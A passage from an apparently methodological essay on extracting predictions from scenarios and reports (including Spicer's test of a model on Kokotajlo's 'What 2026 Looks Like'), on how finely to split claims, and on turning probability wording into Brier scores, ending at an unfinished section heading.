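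The method needs care when applied to predictions, because only 16.5% of the implied questions concerned a meaning the claim itself hinted at. About three quarters required knowledge of the subject or the wider context. For the Norland report, "Is the battery large enough to affect evening prices?" would be a good question of this kind, but the author hasn't predicted the answer. An extractor should therefore generate implied content freely and keep an item only if readers would feel misled if the event didn't happen.

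Several models could replace the independent coders who have to agree on an implied prediction, and would be cheaper. But models trained on similar text may overinterpret the same hints, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

### Spicer's test on "What 2026 Looks Like"

Few people have tested how well a model finds predictions in a scenario. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the organisation Sage began with an easier text, a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov from which the consultancy Arb Research had already taken 14 predictions. A model listed 15 predictions, which together matched 10 of Arb's 14. Spicer suspected that the model had left out two of the other four as unrelated to technology, and had merged the remaining two with similar predictions about space.

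The models also found different numbers of predictions from run to run. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 in the same article, even with its randomness setting at zero, and OpenAI's o1 found between 12 and 17. A single run is therefore not a reliable way to count the predictions in a text.

In 2025 Spicer tried a harder text, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It describes 2022 to 2026 year by year, mostly in the present tense. A model asked for a scenario might well use the same form.

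Spicer first went through the sections on 2022 to 2024 by hand and noted every meaningful prediction, including vague ones such as "The hype is building". A script then divided the text into chunks of at most 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), without splitting paragraphs. OpenAI's o3-mini processed each chunk twice, first to list the predictions and then, given that list, to find more. Spicer had tried several strategies and chose this one because its total came closest to the manual count.

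Spicer found 33 predictions and the model found 29, of which Spicer judged 23 valid. The model's precision was therefore 23/29, or 79%.

Spicer had missed two of the valid predictions. One was in the section on 2024, where Kokotajlo wrote that AI persuasion was "historically" first used on a large scale to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022. He phrased this as history, but he was writing in 2021, so it was a prediction. The other was in an aside that contained the word "predict". People miss predictions too, so a list made by one person can't be assumed to be complete.

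The model made several kinds of mistake. It merged separate predictions, for instance by combining the size, cost and training time of the largest AI models in one item. It invented dates, turning a passage in the 2024 section about China bringing forward its plans for Taiwan into a prediction for 2030. It also missed some predictions, including the statement that AIs "don't do any clever deceptions of humans". Predictions that something won't happen may be especially easy to overlook.

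The instructions probably caused some of these errors. The extraction prompt, which Spicer published under the username jonnyspicer, told the model to use its "best judgment" to choose a year if the text gave none. It also told the model to leave out vague predictions, but Spicer's own list included them, so the model may have omitted some predictions because it followed the prompt. The prompt's worked example was the scenario's section on 2023 with a sample answer, so the results for that section are not a fair test of how the model would handle an unfamiliar text.

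Spicer also had the model grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023, using a rubric from Arb Research. Correctness runs from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right). Difficulty runs from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). The model's grades differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 points for correctness and 0.83 for difficulty.

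A gap of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2 is very large. Spicer graded 12 of the 19 predictions for those two years as right, 5 as ambiguous and 2 as wrong. Someone who gave all 19 the top grade without reading them would have differed from Spicer by only 0.47 points on average. The model had no web search, which explains some of the disagreement but not why the model also graded a prediction about 2030.

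### Estimating how many predictions both readers missed

Neither list was complete, so recall has no obvious denominator. Biologists who count fish in a lake have the same difficulty. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish. This is the capture-recapture method, and its simplest formula is

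N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number caught both times and N is the estimated total.

Here n₁ is the number of predictions Spicer found, 33, and n₂ is the number of valid ones the model found, 23. Spicer reported missing two of those 23, so I take the other 21 to be on both lists. The estimated total is 33 × 23 / 21, or about 36. The two lists together contain 35 different predictions, which suggests that only about one is on neither list. On the same assumption, the model's recall was 21/33, or 64%, and Spicer's was 21/23, or 91%.

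One item from the model may cover several of Spicer's, which complicates the comparison. If splitting such items added five matches to the model's list, its recall would rise to 26/33, or 79%, but the estimated total would fall only slightly, from 36.1 to 35.5.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes one reader's chance of finding a prediction doesn't depend on whether the other reader found it. In practice, both readers will find the obvious predictions and tend to miss the subtle ones. Suppose a text contains 40 obvious predictions and 20 subtle ones, and each reader finds 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each list will have about 40 items, with about 33 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 48, although the text contains 60. The estimate is too low when readers miss the same predictions, so 36 is better read as a rough minimum for Kokotajlo's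 scenario.

Two runs of one model are likely to share more blind spots than a model and a person do, so using two runs as the readers would give a more misleading estimate.

### Longer documents and text written by models

A much larger test had less encouraging results. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could find the forward-looking claims in 50 filings by companies about to go public. Almost all of the filings were longer than 128,000 tokens, and the average claim was only 37 tokens long. No model's precision reached 18%. Gemma 4 31B had the best recall, at 83%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 score, at 27.6%. Haiku's recall was nearly four times its precision, which implies that it marked nearly four times as much as the annotators did.

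These figures probably make the models look worse than they were. Three annotators read each filing, and the reference list contains only passages that at least two of them marked. A real claim found by a model and only one annotator therefore counted as the model's mistake. Also, none of the ten models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Even so, a precision below 18% is far lower than Spicer's 79%, and success on a short scenario may not carry over to a very long report.

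The models also missed claims on some subjects more often than on others. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 75% of the claims about market opportunities but only 40% of those about a company's organisation and culture, the subject on which nine of the ten models did worst. If the missed predictions differ in difficulty from the rest, a score based on the extracted ones will be biased, and adding more reports won't correct the bias.

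How a study matches extracted claims to a reference list also matters. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a system that splits research papers into finer claims than the available reference lists do. A valid fine claim may match nothing on a coarser list, which makes the measured precision too low. Having a person compare each extracted claim with the text itself is better, and *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) does this for precision. For recall, it reports that a model's claims matched 190 of 338 human-written claims about a US election (56%), but this includes partial matches, some more general than the original. Partial matches are risky for predictions because "power prices will fall" can come true when "evening power prices will begin to fall before the battery opens" does not.

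All of these tests use text written by people. There seems to be no published test of how completely a system finds the predictions in text written by a model. DEER, by Han and colleagues, comes closest because it extracts claims from model-written reports, but it checks them against sources, not outcomes. It would count one of its examples, "The enhanced efficiency will reduce the land area required for solar farms", as supported if the cited source backed it up, even if the prediction turned out to be false.

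One way to measure an extractor's recall would be to give a model a list of predictions, ask it to work them into a report and count how many the extractor recovers. The number of planted predictions would be known, so recall on them could be calculated without using capture-recapture to estimate the total. But a model told to include a prediction may state it more plainly than one that makes it in passing, so recall on planted predictions could overstate recall on the others.

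## Splitting passages into separate predictions

The number of claims an extractor produces depends on how finely it splits each sentence. Suppose Norland's grid battery opens in July 2027 instead of the spring, and everything else in the sentence happens as predicted. A coder who treats the sentence as one claim will mark it false, while one who splits it into predictions A to E will mark four of the five true.

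Choosing how finely to split a passage, or its granularity, involves a trade-off. Small claims show where an error lies, such as when the author was wrong about the battery but right about the election. But they can lose context they need. On its own, "prices will begin to fall" is bound to come true somewhere. Large claims keep their context, but one wrong detail makes the whole claim false.

### Four units for splitting text

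In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people. Annotators split the biographies into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden.

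Splitting text into atomic facts works well for biographies, but some statements lose their meaning when split that far. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) give an example in *VERISCORE*, a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Their method, which the previous section compared with Claimify, therefore extracts larger claims, each describing a single event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it, such as time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim with three parts, and it counts as supported only if the evidence supports all three.

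Larger claims are harder to confirm. Annotators compared 320 of these claims with search results and found that 55% were supported and under 3% were contradicted. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the results neither supported nor contradicted at least one part. The final score treats inconclusive and contradicted claims alike, so an unconfirmable detail lowers the score as much as a false one. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on making long answers more factual, still uses the method as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

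A claim can also stay short but include just enough context to fix its meaning, so that as many documents as possible could still support it. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) calls this a molecular fact and discusses a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A page about another Ann Jansson could seem to confirm this. Adding "the Swedish footballer" to the claim prevents the mistake, but adding her club and date of birth too would rule out almost every page that might support it.

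Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims about people who share a name. An automatic checker reached the right verdict, using the right person's documents, for 68.7% of the atomic facts and 74.7% of the molecular ones. On claims that human annotators had marked unsupported, its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 38.8%, which is still poor.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents each claim as a base triple (subject, relation, object) and keeps any modifiers, such as time, place or cause, as separate qualifiers. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. If the checker rejects the claim, it also marks which part is wrong, which can be a single qualifier.

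Applied to forecasts, the four approaches might represent prediction B as follows:

| Unit | Prediction B |
|---|---|
| Atomic facts | "Power prices will fall"; "The fall will affect evening prices"; "The fall will begin before the battery opens" |
| Molecular facts | The same claims, with "in Norland" added and the battery identified |
| Claim with modifiers | "Evening power prices in Norland will begin to fall before its grid battery opens" |
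| Base triple with qualifiers | (evening power prices in Norland, will begin to, fall), with the qualifier "before: the grid battery opens" |

### TriQua's scoring rule

TriQua counts each base triple as one unit and each qualifier as another, so a claim with m qualifiers contributes m + 1 units. After removing duplicates, it computes

score = supported units / all units

If only the year in the French example were wrong, the claim would earn two units out of three. VeriScore would give it nothing.

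The score for the Norland sentence depends heavily on how finely the sentence is split. Its five predictions have one qualifier each, which makes ten units. Opening the battery in July makes only one of these units wrong, so the same outcome scores 90% by units, 80% by predictions and 0% by sentences.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had collected. They repeated the test using five models to do the splitting and checking. On average, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 0.079 to 0.085, depending on the model, and VeriScore's by 0.087 to 0.090. TriQua's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the human ones. RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers, had larger errors than TriQua but often ranked the biographies just as well.

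Liu and colleagues also tested TriQua's claims with each triple and its qualifiers counted as a single unit. The average error rose to between 0.092 and 0.101, a bigger change than switching to VeriScore would have caused. This is good evidence that the unit affects the score. It is weaker evidence that small units are better, because the human scores are based on atomic facts, which gives any method that counts small units an advantage in reproducing them.

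### Does splitting help the checker?

In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into atomic facts did little to improve the accuracy of checking them. The tests used ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4's accuracy (averaged over supported and unsupported claims) went from 75.3% to 75.6%, and the change for seven smaller checkers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive. However, the datasets supplied the relevant documents, and splitting may still help a checker that has to search for them.

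Models newer than GPT-4 haven't reversed the result. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B a set of short claims with evidence, its F1 score was 87.6% without splitting and 83.5% with TriQua. For a larger Qwen model, the gap was only 0.3 points. Splitting lowers the score partly because the whole claim is rejected if any part is. If a checker accepts each true part 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a true claim with four parts only 81% of the time.

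*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examines why splitting helped in some studies and hurt in others. Smaller claims are easier to check, but splitting introduces errors, such as dropped context or changed meaning. Weak checkers benefit more from simpler claims than strong checkers do, so splitting is more likely to help them overall.

The method of splitting also affects accuracy. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) compared checking claims directly with two ways of splitting them first. One sorted each claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a dataset of short claims, this reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. Across the study, checking each verdict again against the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The other method split each claim into as many atomic facts as it contained, and Gemma's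 accuracy on FEVER rose to 93.3%. Across two models and four datasets, atomic splitting did better than direct checking in four of the eight combinations. It did worse in the rest, by at most 5.3 points.

Splitting seems to work best when each part has its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports improvements only under that condition. When the checker saw the same evidence for every part, splitting didn't help and sometimes made results worse. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, splitting helped particularly with claims that were partly right, as many forecasts will be. When a compound claim is left whole, a checker can accept it on evidence for only some of its parts, a recurring error in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

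But evidence for each part of a claim doesn't always support the whole claim. Suppose one article reports that a battery opened in Norland in April, and another describes the national grid battery without saying when it will open. The April battery could be a small private one rather than the grid battery. Dey and Collomosse call this error patchwork aggregation, because the documents support separate parts of the claim without describing the same event. They add a final step that compares the full claim with short passages of the evidence and can withdraw a "supported" verdict if no passage strongly supports the claim. Such errors became less common with this step on all four datasets.

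### Why the best size depends on the checker

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) gave several checkers claims of different sizes. They merged atomic facts into claims containing up to 16 facts, and split some facts into pieces, some of them trivial, such as "String exists". They measured each checker's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false", and found that confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.88).

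The claim size that produced the highest confidence varied by checker. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts. T5-3B, a smaller model trained specifically for this task, was most confident about claims containing four facts. A larger claim gives the checker more context to match against the evidence but also more details to verify, and models may differ in how well they handle each.

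Lu and colleagues used this result to build dynamic decomposition, which trains a small model to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further, and rewards it when the checker's confidence rises. Compared with fixed ways of splitting, it raised confidence by 0.07 on average, and raised accuracy by 0.12 on claims from Perplexity AI that contained two or four facts.

On ChatGPT's claims, the checker's extra confidence was much less useful because more of its verdicts were wrong. For claims of four facts with retrieved evidence, accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 80.9% to 88.7% for the fixed methods. A project should therefore choose claim size by measuring accuracy on a sample that people have already checked.

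A prediction can be checked in parts and still scored as a whole. For example, a checker can look separately for the battery's opening and for its date, then combine the results into one verdict on prediction A. How a passage is split for scoring should depend on what the author predicted, so a better checker shouldn't change it.

### Dates and probabilities limit the split

A forecast needs a deadline, and a coder who splits a sentence too far can easily lose it. If "the battery opens in spring 2027" becomes "the battery opens" and "the opening is in spring 2027", the first claim can never be shown false, because the battery could always open later. The date, place and any threshold should stay with the event, as they do in VeriScore's claims.

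Partial credit is also harder to justify for forecasts. Under TriQua's rule, the forecast would get one unit of credit out of two if the battery opened in July. But the Brier score requires a probability for each unit, and the sentence gives only one, for an opening in the spring. Coders can note that the prediction missed by a few weeks, which is useful information about the author, but they should score it as a failure.

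A single probability word sometimes covers two events. "The government will probably lose its majority and resign" most naturally means that both things will probably happen. If a coder splits this sentence and gives each half a probability of 0.7, the probability of both is only 0.49, assuming independence. The author would then seem to doubt an outcome described as probable. Coders should keep such a pair together unless the wording gives each event its own probability.

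### Four scores for one sentence

Suppose that readers attach the following probabilities to the Norland predictions, and that only A fails:

| Prediction | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the battery opens in spring 2027 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| B: evening prices begin to fall before it opens | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| C: Norland holds an election in June 2027 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
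| D: the government loses its majority in that election | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| E: the government claims the credit for lower prices | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The squared errors add up to 1.005, so the mean Brier score is 0.201. If the coder scores only the three asserted predictions (B, D and E), the mean is 0.064. This lower score leaves out the author's one mistake, because the sentence presupposes the battery's opening instead of asserting it.

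The coder could instead treat the sentence as one claim, which is false because the battery was late. If readers take the whole sentence to express a probability of 0.8, the claim scores 0.64. If the coder multiplies the probabilities of A, B, D and E, the claim has a probability of 0.378 and scores 0.143.

| What the coder scores | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All five predictions | 0.201 |
| The three asserted predictions | 0.064 |
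| The whole sentence, read at 0.8 | 0.640 |
| The whole sentence, calculated at 0.378 | 0.143 |

The highest and lowest scores differ by a factor of ten, although the words and events are the same. The reading of 0.8 is also inconsistent with the readings of the parts, because a combination of events can't be more probable than its least probable member, which here is D at 0.7. This common mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and a fluent sentence full of confident verbs may well encourage it.

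Multiplying the probabilities can also worsen the author's score. If all five predictions had come true, the sentence would have scored 0.387 at a probability of 0.378, while the five predictions scored separately would have averaged 0.041.

Granularity affects the Brier score even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster's probability q is exactly right, the expected score is q(1 − q). This averages 0.139 over all five predictions and 0.186 over the three asserted ones, and it is 0.235 for the whole sentence, which has a probability of 0.378. Two equally good models could therefore differ in score by almost 0.1 just because coders split their reports differently.

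### Conjunction, entailment and independence

C is missing from the product because D entails it. The government can't lose its majority in the June election unless that election takes place, so the probability that both C and D come true is the probability of D, 0.7. Multiplying by 0.95 too would count the risk of a postponed election twice.

This assumes that the 0.7 already allows for a postponement. A reader could also take "likely to lose its majority in the June election" to mean that defeat is likely if the election goes ahead. The probability of D would then be 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, and the probability of the whole sentence would be 0.359. Coders should tell readers which probability they want.

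Multiplying the other probabilities assumes that the predictions are independent, meaning that learning whether one came true wouldn't change the probability of the others. That is doubtful here because a government can hardly take credit for lower prices unless prices have fallen. If E never happens without B, B drops out of the product for the same reason as C. The probability of the sentence then rises to 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.47, and its score rises from 0.143 to 0.223.

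If we assume nothing about how the events are related, the probability of the sentence could be anything from 0.15 to 0.7. The upper limit is the probability of D. For the lower limit, the chances that A, B, D and E fail add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.85. The chance that at least one fails can't exceed this sum, so the chance that all four succeed is at least 0.15. The sentence's score could therefore be anything from 0.02 to 0.49.

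Scoring the predictions separately is usually better, because calculating the mean Brier score doesn't require assuming that they are independent. Dependence still matters when estimating how uncertain that mean is, which a later section covers. However, separate scoring can penalise one surprise twice. If Norland postponed its election, C would score 0.90 and D would score 0.49.

One solution is to score D only if the election takes place, using the conditional probability 0.7 / 0.95, or about 0.74. This applies the earlier rule for conditional predictions to a condition that the sentence presupposes. Min and colleagues faced a similar problem. Their annotators labelled some facts irrelevant because those facts depended on an earlier one that turned out to be unsupported.

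### Repeated and trivial claims

Splitting too finely can produce several claims with nearly the same meaning. Song and colleagues found that the extraction method SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. The last claim entails the other three, so if it is true, the text gets credit four times.

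Counting a repeated forecast twice can raise or lower a Brier score. If a report states D in both its summary and its body, counting it twice lowers the Norland score from 0.201 to 0.183. Counting A twice instead raises it to 0.303. Mandel and Barnes counted repeated judgments in intelligence reports only once, which avoids giving extra weight to whatever an author repeats.

Trivial predictions almost always improve the score. If a splitter adds five predictions such as "Norland will still have a power grid in June", readers give each a probability of 0.99, and all five come true, the mean Brier score falls from 0.201 to 0.101, and the author seems twice as accurate without having forecast anything else of interest.

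Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes a way to detect overlap automatically. It groups claims together when one entails another and then computes the entropy of the groups:

entropy = −Σ P(g) log P(g)

where P(g) is the share of claims in group g. Five unrelated predictions would have an entropy of log 5, or about 1.61. In the Norland sentence, C and D belong in the same group because D entails C, which reduces the entropy to 1.33. For texts with the same number of claims, a low value suggests that some of them overlap.

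Coders should still keep two claims from the same group if one can come true without the other. C can come true when D fails, because the election could take place and the government could keep its majority, so the two predictions test different things. But "The government will lose its majority in June" and "the June election will end the government's majority" must both come true or both fail, so coders should delete one of them.

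The list should also exclude claims that the text entails but nobody would think of as predictions. A battery that opens in spring 2027 will also have opened by the end of 2027, 2028 and so on, and a splitter could generate any number of these easy predictions.

### Choosing and reporting granularity

Different splitters often produce different lists of claims from the same text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several methods to the same biographies and got different factuality scores. Gunjal and Durrett report that the average number of claims per biography in that work ranged from 20.2 to 32.9. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those 66.

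Two careful splitters can disagree even when they follow the same written definition. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) define an atomic claim as one that can't be divided further, keeps the original meaning, is worth verifying, and makes sense out of context. They trained Llama 3 8B on 350 Chinese answers that people had split under this definition. The model's claims matched the human ones with an F1 score of only 41% when the wording had to be identical, which is a strict test, and about 64% when near matches counted.

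The following rules won't remove that disagreement, but they make its effect on the score visible:

1. Treat one event, with the date, place and threshold needed to resolve it, as one prediction. Split a sentence only where the parts could come true or fail separately.
2. Keep a combination whole if the author gave it a single probability, and have readers judge the combination itself. Don't multiply probabilities unless there is good reason to think the events are independent.
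3. Merge predictions that mean the same thing. If one prediction merely entails another, keep both only if the text commits to both and the weaker one could realistically fail. Decide in advance whether to score the stronger one conditionally.
4. Test the finished list for entailment and coverage, as in the previous section. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends removing any claim that fails the entailment test, since the splitter may have invented it.
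5. Finish splitting before looking at outcomes, and use the same method, prompt and model version for every text in a comparison.
6. Report the number of predictions in each text and how many the coders merged or removed.
7. Recalculate the score after averaging within each sentence, so that a sentence with five predictions counts no more than a sentence with one. If this changes which model comes out ahead, the ranking depends on the granularity and the report should say so.

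## Reading a probability from the wording

The previous section assumed probabilities for the five Norland predictions, such as 0.90 for the battery opening in spring. Scoring a real report requires a way to estimate these probabilities, and four of the five predictions contain no probability word on which to base an estimate.

The probabilities can come from human readers, a language model, a published table of probability words, or a model's token probabilities. Some of these sources estimate the inferred probability, which is the probability a reader would take from the text. Others estimate a model's confidence in the prediction, which can be much higher or lower than the confidence its text expresses.

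### How much people disagree about "likely"

Lehner and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Beyth-Marom in which people interpreted "likely" as anything from 0.3 to 0.8. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Beyth-Marom's work for a range of 0.55 to 0.85 covering the middle half of answers. The two summaries are slightly inconsistent, since the middle half can't extend beyond the full range, but both ranges are wide. If Norland's government keeps its majority, a forecast that it was "likely" to lose it gets a Brier score of 0.09 when "likely" is read as 0.3 and 0.64 when it is read as 0.8.

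"Possible" is even vaguer. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, people use and interpret it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or, at the same base rate, when its consequences are severe. For example, readers may assign a higher probability to a "likely" blackout than to a "likely" delay if the two are equally common.

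The probabilities people assign to opposite phrases also don't necessarily add up to 1. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people put "quite likely" at 0.79 on average and "quite unlikely" at 0.11, where symmetry would give 0.21. A coder who changes "quite unlikely to keep its majority" to "quite likely to lose its majority" may therefore shift the forecast by about ten percentage points. It is safer to ask readers what probability the original phrase conveys and subtract their answer from 1.

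The direction of a phrase also affects which forecaster seems right. Teigen (2025) describes asking people about two forecasts of the oil price. One forecaster called a price of $20 "possible" and the other called it "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought "not quite certain" expressed the higher probability. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, and two thirds of them judged the forecaster who said "possible" to be more right. A grader who scores prose by overall impression could make the same mistake, so it is better to assign the phrase a probability before looking at the outcome.

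### The inferred probability method

The closest precedent for scoring a model's report is the method that Lehner and colleagues published in 2012. It has five steps:

1. Coders list the document's events in their original wording, using the protocol described earlier.
2. Several readers receive the list and the full document. For each event, they write down the probability that the document expresses, whatever they believe themselves. They can leave an event blank.
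3. The researchers average the readings for each event.
4. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor the readings, judge whether each event occurred. They get the events in the past tense, with no sign of whether the document expected them to happen.
5. The researchers compare the averages with the outcomes, using the same measures as for numerical forecasts.

Some examples come from a US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, published in 2007. Three readers gave these probabilities for the period from January 2007 to mid-2009:

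| Wording in the estimate | Readings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk "continue to resist violently" | 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for Iraqi Baathists | 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Outside actors are "not likely to be a major driver of violence" | 0.80, 0.85, blank | 0.83 |
| Turkey "is determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in Iraq | 0.70, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.50 |

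The number in the third row is the probability that outside actors will not be a major driver. In the last row, the estimate describes an intention, and the readers disagreed about how far it also predicts success. Their average of 0.50 looks like a forecast of even odds, but only one reader understood the estimate that way. Anyone using the method should therefore keep the individual readings as well as the average.

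### Results for the 14 documents

Lehner and colleagues applied the method to nine documents from Stratfor, three from Jane's and two National Intelligence Estimates. The readers were six MITRE Corporation employees, most of them with professional experience in intelligence or policy. Three read everything, and the other three read only the two Estimates. For all but one of the 237 events in the documents, most readers were willing to give a probability. Their probabilities correlated fairly well with one another.

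Human judges determined the outcomes of 187 of the events, of which 115 had happened and 72 had not. The average probability read from the wording was 0.744 for the events that happened and 0.517 for those that did not. The mean absolute error (the average distance between probability and outcome) was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for answering 0.5 every time.

Calibration looked much better. Lehner and colleagues rounded each average reading to the nearest tenth, then compared each level with the share of its events that had happened. The average difference was 0.11. At the 0.9 level, for example, 41 of 51 events (about 80%) had happened.

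These two results are compatible. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every event 0.75 has an expected absolute error of 0.375, because the error is 0.25 for the three quarters of events that happen and 0.75 for the rest. Lehner and colleagues argue that authors mostly write about uncertain events they consider probable. Absolute error also rewards exaggeration, and Lehner and colleagues do not claim that it is a proper scoring rule.

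To check whether having readers infer the probabilities had distorted the results, the researchers compared the documents' calibration index with those from two studies in which political analysts had given numbers directly. The documents scored 0.018, and the other studies scored 0.014 and 0.025 (lower is better). The three studies covered different events, so the check is rough, but it would have exposed a method that produced nonsense. *A comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) later built on the method to compare analysts' reports with crowd forecasts of events from the same reports.

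### Readings before and after the events

For 11 of the documents, the readers worked years after the forecast period had ended. They may have known that an event had happened and unknowingly read its forecast as more confident than it was. This hindsight bias would make the documents look more accurate.

Even a small bias from knowing the outcomes can noticeably lower the Brier score. Suppose that 75% of the events described as "probable" happen. If readers who don't know the outcomes take the word to mean 0.75, the average score is 0.188. If readers who know the outcomes shift each reading by 0.05 toward what happened, the score falls to 0.153.

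For three Stratfor documents about 2011, the readers gave their probabilities in March of that year. Lehner and colleagues compared these with the readings they had collected afterwards. "Separation" in the table is the average reading for events that happened minus the average for events that did not:

| Documents | Events | Separation | Mean absolute error | Average deviation from perfect calibration |
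|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 read afterwards | 135 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Stratfor, read afterwards | 59 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Stratfor, read beforehand | 52 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The early readings were more accurate than the later ones, which is the opposite of what hindsight bias should have produced. Lehner and colleagues conclude that their data contain no evidence of bias.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because the early and late readings are of different documents. The early readings were more accurate only because of one document, on Sudan in 2011. Fourteen of its 16 events did not happen, and readers had given those 14 an average probability of 0.075. Without that document, the mean absolute error of the early readings rises to about 0.40, slightly worse than the 0.38 for the Stratfor documents, which were read after the events. A proper test would give the same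 document to one group of readers before the events and to another group afterwards.

This problem is easy to avoid with text from a language model, because readers can give their probabilities on the day the model writes it. For older texts, Lehner and colleagues recommend including some readers who don't know the subject. Asking readers separately for their own probability, as the study did for the 2011 documents, also helps because it reminds them that their own probability can differ from the one the text implies.

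### A language model as the reader

Paying several people to read hundreds of reports is expensive, and a model can read them in minutes. Using a model wasn't an option until recently. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reports that probability words had very little influence on two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, unless the models received special training.

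Two years later, most models tested could do the task. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was. They asked ten models the same kind of question, and seven agreed with the typical human answer more often than individual people did.

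*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) tested 19 models on 11 probability expressions, each given without a surrounding sentence. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%.

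Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four small models had average errors of more than 26 points, so always answering 50 would have worked better. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier, but it confused some of the small ones, including one that began to estimate how likely someone was to type the prompt.

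A more serious problem is that a model's own opinion of a statement can affect the probability it reads from the wording. Belem and colleagues repeated their experiment with statements that were clearly true or false, such as claims about the capital of Peru. The models were asked how likely the speaker thought each statement was, but the six best models rated the same probability words an average of 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect.

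When a model reads a probability from a report's wording, its own information about the event could distort the forecasting score in two ways. A model whose training data includes the outcome has something like hindsight bias. A model without that data may still assign its own probability to the outcome of Norland's election and shift its reading towards it. If the same model wrote the report, its reading may reflect the probability it assigned more than the wording it used, and a comparison of the two would then understate the difference.

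These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at separating the two questions. Petridis and colleagues didn't test this, because their expressions described no particular event. A project can test its own model by reversing some forecasts. The model should give "likely to lose its majority" and "likely to keep its majority" about the same probability. If it doesn't, what it has learned about the government is probably affecting the reading. Using a model whose training data ends before the events, without web access, removes most of the risk of hindsight.

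### A fixed table of words and numbers

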